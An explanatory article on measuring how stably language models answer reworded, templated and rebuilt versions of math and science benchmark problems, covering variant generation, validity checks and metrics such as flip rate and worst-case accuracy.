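# Local stability of language model reasoning: testing answers on reworded and rebuilt problems, and mapping where they stay correct

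## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to be locally stable?

A language model is a program that continues text, and people now use such models to solve problems in arithmetic, science and logic. The local stability of a model's reasoning is the degree to which the model stays correct when someone alters one of those problems a little. Researchers study it by taking one problem, making many altered versions of it, putting them all to the model and recording which answers are right. Here is a small problem of the kind they use:

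> Maya bakes 4 trays of muffins with 6 muffins on each tray. She sells 15 muffins. How many muffins does she have left?

The solution takes two steps: 4 × 6 = 24, then 24 − 15 = 9. Now consider four versions of it.

- New names: "Tomas bakes 4 trays of muffins with 6 muffins on each tray. He sells 15 muffins. How many muffins does he have left?" The answer is still 9.
- New wording: "Maya's oven turned out 4 trays, each holding 6 muffins. Customers bought 15. What number of muffins remain?" Still 9.
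- New numbers: "Maya bakes 7 trays of muffins with 8 muffins on each tray. She sells 19 muffins. How many muffins does she have left?" The steps are the same, but the answer is now 56 − 19 = 37.
- Added condition: "Maya bakes 4 trays of muffins with 6 muffins on each tray. She drops one full tray and throws its muffins away. She sells 15 muffins. How many muffins does she have left?" The solution gains a step, 24 − 6 − 15, and the answer is 3.

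The original problem is the *anchor* and each altered version is a *variant*. The *neighbourhood* is the anchor and the variants that count as close to it under a stated rule. For example, the rule "change only the names" includes the variant with Tomas but excludes the one with 7 trays. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026), a framework for explaining how models reason, represents the neighbourhood as a finite set, $N(x) = \{x^{(0)}, x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(K)}\}$, where $x^{(0)}$ is the anchor and the rest are its $K$ variants. A rule such as "any rewording" allows far more variants than anyone could test, so in practice the set is a sample.

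Write $f(x')$ for the model's answer to a version $x'$ and $y(x')$ for the correct answer to that same version. The *correct region* is the part of the neighbourhood where the two agree:

$$\{x' \in N(x) : f(x') = y(x')\}.$$

A *flip* is a change from correct on the anchor to wrong on a variant. For example, a model flips if it answers 9 on the anchor but 39 on the reworded version because it added the 15 instead of subtracting it. A *reverse flip* is a change from wrong on the anchor to correct on a variant. The correct answer $y$ depends on the version, so a model that still answers 9 on the dropped-tray problem is wrong.

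### Keeping the answer and keeping the steps

An *answer-preserving change* alters names, wording, order or layout but not the correct answer, so a researcher can copy the answer from the anchor. A *structure-preserving change* keeps the solution steps but may change the correct answer, so someone must recompute it. Yang uses structure-preserving changes, introducing new parameters, new entities and adjusted conditions while keeping the overall solution structure. Yang then gets the new answers from a language model and tools such as calculators. Maya's dropped tray fits neither definition because it changes both the steps and the answer.

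Changing only the numbers in a problem can make it nonsensical or, more subtly, change the steps needed to solve it. If Maya sells 30 muffins, the arithmetic gives −6, which makes no sense. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) includes a sample problem about counting the different groups of two marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. There is 1 group with two yellows and there are 6 with two different colours, which makes 7. If Tom has two yellow marbles, the answer is still 7. If he has only one, he can't choose two yellows, so the answer is 6 and the solution has one less step. Variants therefore need a *validity check*, a test that each one keeps the meaning or structure it is supposed to keep.

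### Correct or merely consistent

*Consistency* means giving the same answer, or using the same method, across variants, even if that answer or method is wrong. The table shows three invented models, with the correct answer to each version in the column heading.

| Model | Anchor (9) | New names (9) | New wording (9) | New numbers (37) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 37 | Stably right |
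| B | 24 | 24 | 24 | 56 | Stably wrong |
| C | 9 | 9 | 39 | 37 | Unstable |

Model B always multiplies but leaves out the sale. Its method is consistent but never correct, and a test that only compared its answers to the first three versions with one another would pass it. Model C's correct region covers three of the four versions, with one flip. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), makes much the same distinction between poor performance and performance that looks adequate but is unstable.

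A correct answer is also weaker evidence than correct reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) point out in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that some solutions reach the right final number by flawed steps. In the muffin problem, a model that wrongly subtracts 6 from 15 still gets the correct answer, 9. It would get the same answer for Tomas and under any rewording, so it would look stably right. With the new numbers, the same method gives 19 − 8 = 11, but the correct answer is 37. So a neighbourhood made only of answer-preserving changes can miss a fault that a single structure-preserving change reveals.

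### Where the idea came from

The idea of stability around a point predates its use on language models and is clearest in image classification. An image is a grid of numbers, so the size of a change to it has an obvious definition. *DeepFool* (2015) measures a classifier's robustness at an image by the smallest change that alters the label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter built classifiers whose label provably stays constant inside a ball around the image. If the ball has radius 1, a change within it could alter one pixel by 255 or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

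Text has no agreed counterpart to that radius. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) examines the obvious candidate, a ball around each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word). Almost no point in such a ball corresponds to a word, and the embeddings of "good" and "bad" can be close together. Counting swapped words works little better, because no series of small word-for-word swaps turns "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller". The muffin problem shows the same difficulty. Changing 4 trays to 5 alters one character and changes the answer, while the reworded version alters most of the sentence and keeps the answer the same. Any claim about the *severity* of a change to a text, meaning how large it is, therefore needs to specify a scale.

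Software testing offers a way to find faults without an answer key. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, considered a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester cannot easily confirm that the path is the shortest. But if the network has no one-way links, the shortest distance is the same in both directions, so the tester can swap the endpoints, run the program again and compare the distances. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives a simpler example: negating a number should not change its square. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define it as a condition that must hold if the system is correct, so a violation reveals a fault even when the tester does not know which output is wrong. A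 system can still satisfy the relation without being correct, as Model B does when it gives the same wrong answer after a name in the problem is changed.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to language processing with CheckList, a testing method and software tool. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the model's output, such as replacing the place name in a sentence whose sentiment the model must classify. Its directional tests make a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message aimed at an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Maya's problem also allows a directional test, since selling one more muffin must lower the answer by one.

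A model passes an invariance test by keeping its answer the same. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) tests for the error of keeping an answer when the correct one has changed, as when a model still answers 9 after Maya drops a tray. The paper proposes that the people who build a dataset take a test item, called the pivot, and edit it by hand in small ways that typically change the correct label. The resulting contrast set samples the local decision boundary, which the paper defines as all inputs within some distance of the pivot, each with its correct label. The distance is left to expert judgement. As with any test that samples a neighbourhood, a wrong answer near the pivot proves that the model departs from the correct boundary, but the paper acknowledges that no number of right answers proves that the model follows it,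 because nobody can label every nearby input.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a score to every possible next token, and a decoding rule uses the scores to choose one. *Greedy decoding* always takes the highest-scoring token. The alternative is to draw at random, giving a token with score $z_i$ a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is a setting called *temperature*. Lower temperatures favour high-scoring tokens more strongly. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one are about 2.7 to 1 at $T = 1$, 4.2 to 1 at $T = 0.7$, and 22,000 to 1 at $T = 0.1$. As $T$ approaches zero, the draw becomes greedy decoding. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0 when they wanted one solution per problem and 0.7 when they wanted a hundred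 different ones.

At a temperature above zero, a model may answer 9 on one run and 39 on another, even when the prompt is identical. This is called *run-to-run variation*. A researcher who ran the anchor once and the variant once might therefore blame the rewording for a flip that could have happened without it. Greedy decoding reduces this variation but does not eliminate it, as Zheng and colleagues note, because details of the software and hardware can still change the output.

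A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Prompts can elicit one, sometimes just by telling the model to think step by step, and many recent models write one unprompted. The model builds on the steps it has already written, so a mistake at 4 × 6 carries through to the final answer unless a later step corrects it. Researchers can use the chain to compare methods as well as answers across a neighbourhood. However, Yang cites earlier findings that written steps often rationalise an answer after the fact, so "the same method" strictly means the same written method.

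### The benchmarks that supply the anchors

Researchers rarely invent their anchors. They take them from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and four names recur.

Cobbe and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems written by people, with roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes 2 to 8 steps of basic arithmetic and has a number as its answer, so Maya's muffin problem would be one of the easier ones. The writers avoided problems that shared a template or differed only in superficial details. A model's score on GSM8K therefore comes from dissimilar problems, and the benchmark by itself contains almost no neighbourhoods.

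MATH is a harder dataset, for which Hendrycks and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from high school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. Each has a worked solution and a final answer in a fixed format, so a program can grade a model's answer by matching. As in the example of Tom's marbles, the numbers in such problems often determine which method works.

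The other two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, are multiple-choice. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and only a few hundred of its questions concern mathematics. GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not readily give the answer. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question is another way to change it while preserving the answer, though the answer key must be updated to match the new order. A model can also answer these questions correctly by guessing.

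### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Benchmark accuracy is the share of problems a model answers correctly when each problem appears in only one version. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, objects that this figure gives little information about whether a trivial rewording changes a model's answer. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier criticized single aggregate scores for making it hard to see where a model fails.

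Suppose 100 problems have ten versions each. Model D is right on all ten versions of 80 problems and wrong on all ten versions of the other 20. Model E is right on eight versions of every problem. Both models have an expected accuracy of 80% on a benchmark that contains one randomly chosen version of each problem. If a model has just answered one version correctly and is then given another version of the same problem, Model D is certain to be right again, while Model E is right with probability 7/9, about 78%. Contrast consistency, a term from Gardner and colleagues, counts a problem only when the model is correct on every version. Model D scores 80% on this measure and Model E scores zero.

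Let $s_i$ be the share of problem $i$'s neighbourhood that lies in the correct region. Accuracy estimates the average of the $s_i$. An average of 0.8 could mean that every $s_i$ is 0.8, or that 80% of them are 1 and the rest are 0. The estimate also assumes that the published version of each problem is typical of its neighbourhood, which may not be true if that version was in the model's training data.

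Comparing only a model's total accuracy on the anchors and on their variants can hide instability. If 100 problems produce ten flips from right to wrong and ten reverse flips from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though the model's correctness changed on a fifth of the problems. Detecting these changes requires comparing each variant's result with the result for its own anchor.

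## How are variants made, and who checks that they keep the meaning?

A flip only counts against a model if the variant's answer key is right. Suppose someone rewords Maya's problem and accidentally writes that customers bought all but 15 of her muffins. The correct answer is now 15. A researcher who copied the 9 from the anchor would mark a model wrong for answering 15 and record a false flip.

Researchers make variants in four main ways. They edit the text by fixed rules, fill in a template, ask a language model to rewrite the problem, or generate the problem from a formal object such as an equation or a logical formula. The methods differ in how much they guarantee about the new answer before anyone checks it.

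### Edits by rule

A short program can change the name Maya to Tomas, write 15 as "fifteen", add typos or put each sentence on its own line. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies many such edits to existing benchmarks. By default, its typo program gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. Another program adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text, and a third scatters runs of one to ten spaces through it.

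A variant keeps the anchor's answer as long as the rule that makes it doesn't change anything the answer depends on. Equations are easy to protect, and Romanou and colleagues shield them from typos, but ordinary words can also carry mathematical meaning. Splitting the words in "greater than", or deleting a small word such as "of" or "to", can make the relation between two quantities unclear. Changing number formats can also cause errors, since a rule that turns 1,500 into 1.500 keeps the value for a German reader but divides it by a thousand for an American one.

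### Templates

A template replaces parts of a problem with variables and states how to compute the answer from them. Here is one for the muffin problem:

> {name} bakes {t} trays of muffins with {m} muffins on each tray. {She/He} sells {s} muffins. How many muffins does {she/he} have left?

- Variables: a name from a list of 20, each with its pronoun; *t* from 2 to 9; *m* from 4 to 12; *s* from 5 to 40.
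- Constraint: *s* < *t* × *m*, so that nobody sells more muffins than they baked.
- Solution formula: *t* × *m* − *s*.

Drawing Leila, 5, 12 and 38 gives a problem whose answer is 60 − 38 = 22. Drawing Omar, 3, 7 and 20 gives 21 − 20 = 1. A draw of 2, 5 and 15 breaks the constraint, so the program discards it. Of the 2,592 possible combinations of numbers, 2,001 satisfy the constraint, so with 20 names the template yields about 40,000 versions.

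Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote 100 templates from GSM8K test problems and drew 50 instances from each. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of these templates in full. In it, a cook peels some food and then sautés it in batches. The total number of pieces must be divisible by both the number she peels per minute and the batch size. If she peels 5 a minute and sautés batches of 20 for 6 minutes each, then 100 pieces take 100/5 + (100/20) × 6 = 50 minutes. The constraint keeps the answer a whole number and also keeps the formula consistent with the story. With 110 pieces, the formula would count five and a half batches, or 33 minutes of sautéing, but a real cook would presumably need a sixth batch and 36 minutes.

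A template guarantees the correct answer to every instance if its formula and constraints are right, but an error in either can affect many instances. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore used a program to confirm that no original value remained in the template's text, that the original values satisfied the constraints, and that the formula returned the original answer. People then read ten random instances per template. After testing the models, the researchers reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, which was sensible because a wrong answer key would count correct responses as errors.

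Fifty instances are still a tiny part of what a template can produce. Mondorf and colleagues argue that random draws can overstate a model's robustness by missing the hard instances, and they search for those instead.

### Rewriting by a language model

A template leaves the sentences around its variables unchanged, so for freer rewording, researchers ask a language model to paraphrase the problem. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o for this. Golsefid used a language model to generate candidate variants for every type of change in the study, making several attempts at different temperatures.

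This method doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. A fluent rewriter can make slips like "all but 15", so the anchor's 9 is only a provisional key until the variant passes a check. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's paraphrases could also make questions easier by standardising their language. If so, stability across these paraphrases is weaker evidence of stability across the many ways people write.

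### Starting from a formal object

The remaining method specifies the mathematics or logic before writing the problem in words. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) mainly uses SymPy, an algebra library, and also tries SMT-LIB, a language for constraints that a solver can test. The solver confirms that a problem is well posed and supplies its answer before the problem is written in English.

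In a simple logic problem, for example, *O* could mean "the bakery is open" and *L* "the lights are on". The premises are *O* → *L* (if the bakery is open, the lights are on) and ¬*L* (the lights are off). A solver tests whether *O* can be true together with both premises and finds that it can't, so the answer to "Is the bakery open?" is no. Changing *O* to mean "it is raining" and *L* to mean "the ground is wet" produces a variant with the same answer. Replacing ¬*L* with *L* changes the correct answer to "cannot tell", because the bakery could then be either open or closed.

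The guarantee covers the formula but not its wording, which usually comes from a language model and can misstate the formula. Even accurate wording can be poor. *Adaptive Problem Generation* reports that SMT-LIB problems often sounded unnatural in English, so it relies on SymPy.

### Checking a candidate

Golsefid's pipeline combines automatic checks. In the first, a program confirms that the numbers the answer depends on, here 4, 6 and 15, still appear in the variant. The faulty "all but 15" rewording passes this check because it contains all three.

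The next check is for textual entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. A language model labels each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and Golsefid requires the variant to entail the anchor. The "all but 15" variant should fail this check because it means Maya has sold 9 muffins, which contradicts the anchor's 15.

The version in which Maya drops a full tray passes both checks even though its answer is 3. It contains every sentence of the anchor, so it entails the anchor, and it keeps the numbers 4, 6 and 15. Some of Golsefid's changes add text on purpose, so the pipeline also uses a language model as a *judge* to decide whether the added text is irrelevant or non-essential. A judge also checks whether paraphrases and typos keep the meaning. Layout changes skip the entailment test because they leave every word and number in place.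 When Golsefid appends conflicting instructions to a problem, the judge is the only check on meaning.

Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed. Golsefid made 389 of those deliberately unanswerable to see whether models would decline, which leaves 4,084 that should keep the anchor's answer. The 79% acceptance rate does not measure how many accepted variants are faulty. Golsefid acknowledges this limitation and recommends comparing a sample with human annotations. If the correct answer had changed in 2% of the 4,084, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong on about 80 tests.

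Romanou and colleagues had people check the four edits most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. For each pairing of a benchmark with one of these edits, three expert annotators examined 35 examples and decided whether the edit had changed or removed information needed for the answer. GPT-5 made the same judgment on 100 examples per pairing, 2,400 in all, and flagged five, so the paper reports that 99.8% of judged cases keep all crucial information. According to the main text, GPT-5 judged every type of edit, but the appendix's count covers only these four.

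The 99.8% figure comes from GPT-5, however, and the agreement figures suggest that the human annotators were stricter. They agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, most of the other 6% must be examples that the annotators flagged and GPT-5 passed. If the annotators saw a typical sample, the share of questions they judged intact would be closer to 94% than 99.8%. They also agreed with one another only 89% of the time, so some cases are probably unclear even to experts.

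Three annotators scored the paraphrases from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the scores were 4 or 5. GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, also scored them and matched the rounded human average 83% of the time. Using the same model to write and judge paraphrases is risky, because if it misreads a problem while writing, it may misread it the same way while judging and miss the error.

When a change preserves a problem's structure, a calculator can reliably recompute the answer if it is given the right expression. If a language model reads "sells" as "receives" and enters 4 × 6 + 15, the calculator correctly returns 39, but that is the wrong answer to the problem. Recomputation therefore protects against arithmetic errors but not misreadings, so Yang's combination of a language model with calculators is only as reliable as the model's reading of the problem.

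### Changes that people classify differently

**Irrelevant clauses.** Mirzadeh and colleagues also added statements to problems that seem relevant but should not affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

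I think the kiwi clause is a fair answer-preserving change, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi.

The case is weaker when the clause could change what the question counts. If three of Maya's muffins are burnt and the question is how many she has left to sell, a sensible reader might well leave them out. Other clauses are meant to change both the solution steps and the answer. A 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 after that costs $31. Mirzadeh and colleagues add a further drop to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes it $24, and then a 25% discount on bills over $10, which makes it $18.

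**Reordered premises.** Golsefid describes R-GSM, a 2024 benchmark that reorders premises only where they are logically independent. This restriction matters because sentence order in a word problem often shows the order of events. If Maya has 24 muffins, sells half and then gives away 3, she has 9 left, but reversing those two steps gives 10.5.

**Larger numbers.** A problem about 40 trays of 60 muffins takes the same two steps as one about 4 trays of 6, but the multiplication is harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to test reasoning rather than arithmetic, so they chose number ranges close to those in GSM8K, and they report that models still calculate accurately within them. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than those in GSM8K. The share of numbers at or below a given size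 differs between the two sets by up to 12 percentage points.

To separate the two kinds of difficulty, Długosz and colleagues give each problem a digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. The muffin anchor has a load of log 4 + log 6 + log 15 ≈ 2.56, and the version with 7, 8 and 19 has a load of about 3.03. Researchers can then test whether variants are still harder than anchors with the same load.

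Yang counts condition adjustments as structure-preserving and relies on a language model to find what it can change without altering the solution. Some adjustments do preserve the structure. If Maya gives 15 muffins to a neighbour instead of selling them, the steps stay the same. But if she sells "15 muffins, or all of them if she has fewer", the solver must first compare 15 with 24, which adds a step even though the answer is still 9. Someone therefore has to inspect each adjustment to see whether it changes the steps.

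### Small edits that break the method

To build the *MATH-Perturb* dataset, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and had 12 PhD students write two variants of each. The original method still works after a *simple* change, but a *hard* change makes it fail, so the problem needs a more difficult method. Both variants had to use as few edits as possible and have a new answer, so that a model couldn't score by repeating the old one. A second annotator checked each answer, and the researchers reviewed every problem on which o1-mini's answer differed from the key.

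One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups and 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. Seating twelve people instead would be a simple change, since the same method gives 12/220, or 3/55. In the hard variant, the three people present in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 720 ordered choices, and the second presenter must sit in the middle, so 10 × 2 = 20 choices qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original condition and answered 1/12.

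Whether two problems use "the same method" depends on how detailed the description of the method is. Both versions in the example divide favourable outcomes by possible outcomes, so they count as different methods only if the description specifies *unordered* groups. Huang and colleagues leave that judgement to their annotators, much as Gardner and colleagues let experts decide how far a variant could be from the pivot.

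The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the 18 models they tested.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Simple changes lowered most models' accuracy only a little, and the losses came mainly from problems in MATH's training set. MetaMath-13B was the extreme case, falling from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the training set but rising from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test set. This suggests that it had learned particular problems more than methods.

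The drop on hard changes is difficult to interpret because the annotators made those problems harder on purpose. Even a model that always detected the altered condition would lose some accuracy. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed eight (40%) and five (25%) of them, respectively, to reusing the original problem's method. These samples are too small to give a precise rate.

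In another experiment that supports this, the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the variant. This helped nearly every model with simple changes. With hard changes, it corrected some answers but made others wrong, and most models gained less than 5%. These models are now old, and newer ones score close to the maximum on the original benchmark. Yang measured 98.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus on 200 MATH problems. Such a high score on the originals doesn't show how well the model would do on the hard variants.

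### How large is a small change?

Huang and colleagues kept their hard edits about as short as their simple ones, so a reader could not tell the two kinds apart by length. Common measures of distance between texts can even differ on which of two variants is closer to the anchor. An example is the 117-character muffin problem with either five spaces added at each end, as Brittlebench does, or "sells" replaced with "buys".

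| | Ten spaces added | "Sells" becomes "buys" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 9 | 39 |
| Character similarity | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Words changed | 0 | 1 |
| Embedding distance | Zero, if the software strips outer spaces | Above zero |

Golsefid measures character similarity as 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. The padded version scores 234/244 (0.959) and the variant with a different answer scores 226/233 (0.970), so this measure ranks the variant with a different answer as closer. Counting changed words ranks the padded version as closer, and so does an embedding that ignores leading and trailing spaces. Golsefid chose a character measure because anyone can reproduce it exactly, and uses separate checks for meaning. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats high similarity as proof that the answer is preserved.

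Similar embeddings do not prove that a variant keeps its original's meaning either. Romanou and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between the embeddings of original and edited questions (1 means that they point in the same direction), and take it as support for preserved meaning. But Huang and colleagues used embeddings to search for each variant's original among all 279 and scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. Simple variants averaged 0.995 and hard ones 0.986, so a variant's embedding can be closest to that of its own original even when the original's solution method no longer works.

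Mondorf and colleagues measure distance between the model's responses instead of between the problems. They calculate how far a new response lies from correct responses to other instances of the same template, either in token edits or in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while writing. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong response lay farther away than a right one 78% of the time by token edits and 80% by hidden states. The figure for perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the problem's text is to the model, was 53%, where chance is 50%. Distance between responses therefore predicts failure much better than perplexity does, but it is available only after the model has answered and differs from one model to the next, so it cannot define a neighbourhood shared by several models.

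## How is stability measured from a sample of variants?

After researchers check the variants and run a model on them, they have a table of right and wrong answers. The table below shows results for an invented Model F on five problems, each with the same four kinds of change. A 1 means right and a 0 means wrong.

| Problem | Anchor | New name | New wording | New layout | New numbers | Share of variants right |
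|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

Number the problems $i = 1, \ldots, n$ and the variants of each problem $j = 1, \ldots, K$. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model is right on anchor $i$, and let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if it is right on variant $j$ of that anchor. The common measures are then:

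| Measure | Definition | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over variants | $\frac{1}{nK}\sum_i\sum_j Y_{ij}$ | 16/20 = 80% |
| Accuracy drop | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i$ minus the mean accuracy over variants | 80% − 80% = 0 |
| Flip rate | Flips divided by the number of variants whose anchor was right | 3/16 = 19% |
| Worst kind of change | $\min_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_i Y_{ij}$ | 80% |
| Share of anchors solved in every variant | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j Y_{ij}$ | 2/5 = 40% |

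Model F solves every variant of only two of the five problems, even though the changes appear to make no difference to it in the first two rows.

"Worst case" can mean either of the last two rows. The first meaning is the worst kind of change, which Romanou and colleagues measure in two ways. Their *largest drop* is the accuracy on the unedited benchmark minus the accuracy under the most damaging change in a group, and their *range* is the gap between the best and worst results in the group. Their published ranges add up only if the unedited version counts as one of the results. Both measures are zero for Model F, because every column contains exactly one error. The second meaning is the worst variant of each problem, which may involve a different kind of change each time. According to Romanou and colleagues, Cao and colleagues argued in 2024 that worst-case performance across variants is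 more informative than the average. When each answer scores 1 or 0, a problem's worst score is 1 only if every variant is right, so the average worst score equals the share of anchors solved in every variant.

That share tends to fall as researchers add variants. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each variant gets all of 4 right 81% of the time, all of 10 right 60% of the time and all of 50 right 8% of the time. Figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same number of variants and drew them in the same way. None of the five measures depends on how far a variant is from its anchor, whereas Golsefid's Collapse Point and magnitude-weighted Stability do.

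### Flips that cancel

Each flip adds one to the gap between the anchor and variant scores, and each reverse flip takes one away, so

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \frac{\text{flips} - \text{reverse flips}}{nK}.$$

Model F has three of each, which is why its drop is zero.

Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, counted both kinds of change for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of problems, each a GSM8K original and a GSM-Symbolic variant with new names and numbers. The model solved them in three ways: by chain of thought, by writing one program, and by writing and running a program step by step.

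| Method | Original (%) | Variant (%) | Drop (points) | Flips | Reverse flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9 | 96.6 | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step program | 96.4 | 95.0 | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

Chain of thought and step-by-step programs have almost the same drop, but correctness changed on 23 pairs with chain of thought and 36 with programs. This difference in the number of changed pairs could be due to chance, since a test comparing all three methods gave a p-value of 0.096.

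The sample is also less varied than its 1,000 pairs suggest, because GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates and many pairs share an anchor. On one problem about corn and cannolis, both program-writing methods failed on 9 of 11 variants. On another, about a pen pal, the step-by-step method was wrong all 8 times on the original but right on 5 of the 8 variants, which accounted for 5 of the method's 11 reverse flips.

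### Paraphrase tests on science questions

The simplest design uses one paraphrase per question. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) applies it to ARC, a benchmark of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. One model rewrote each question, leaving the options unchanged, and another answered both the original and the paraphrase at temperature 0. Two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each served in both roles.

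| Answering model | Question set | Questions | Original | Paraphrased | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 300 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Challenge | 299 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 300 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | Challenge | 299 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

(The second row's drop differs from the subtraction because of rounding.)

Most of the changes were flips, but a minority were reverse flips. The paper gives no counts, although they affect how precise the drop is. With $n$ pairs, $F$ flips and $R$ reverse flips, the standard error of the drop is about

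$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{F + R - \frac{(F-R)^2}{n}}.$$

Mistral's drop of 0.10 on the Easy set is a net loss of about 30 correct answers. If 30 answers flipped from right to wrong and none flipped the other way, the 95% interval would run from 0.07 to 0.13. If 45 flipped from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, it would run from 0.05 to 0.15.

Faulty paraphrases may explain part of the drop. The automatic checks required a paraphrase to differ from the original and be at least 60% as long, but did not test its meaning. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found cases that added or omitted information. A question also kept its original wording if its paraphrase repeatedly failed the checks, which slightly reduces the measured drop.

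Newer models can also lose accuracy on paraphrases. *Magenta* (2026) tested models on reworded versions of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for high school students. K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and K2-Horizon-7B from 80.0% to 70.0%. These are net losses of one and three problems, and 30 problems are too few to estimate the effect precisely. The net loss of one could mean that one answer changed from right to wrong, or that four did while three others changed from wrong to right. When the same models worked with Magenta, a system that connects their reasoning to the proof checker Lean, they solved every problem in both versions.

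### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also measure whether a model gets every variant of certain problems wrong, like Model D, or some variants of every problem, like Model E. They split the variance in correctness into variance between problems and variance between variants of the same problem.

Let $\hat{s}_i$ be the share of problem $i$'s variants that the model gets right, and let $\bar{Y}$ be its mean accuracy over all variants. The distance of any one answer from the overall mean has two parts:

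$$Y_{ij} - \bar{Y} = (Y_{ij} - \hat{s}_i) + (\hat{s}_i - \bar{Y}).$$

Now square both sides and average over all the answers. The cross term disappears because the differences $Y_{ij} - \hat{s}_i$ add up to zero within each problem. A list of ones and zeros with mean $\hat{s}_i$ has variance $\hat{s}_i(1-\hat{s}_i)$, so the result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat{s}_i - \bar{Y})^2}_{\text{variance of item means}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{s}_i(1-\hat{s}_i)}_{\text{mean variance within items}}.$$

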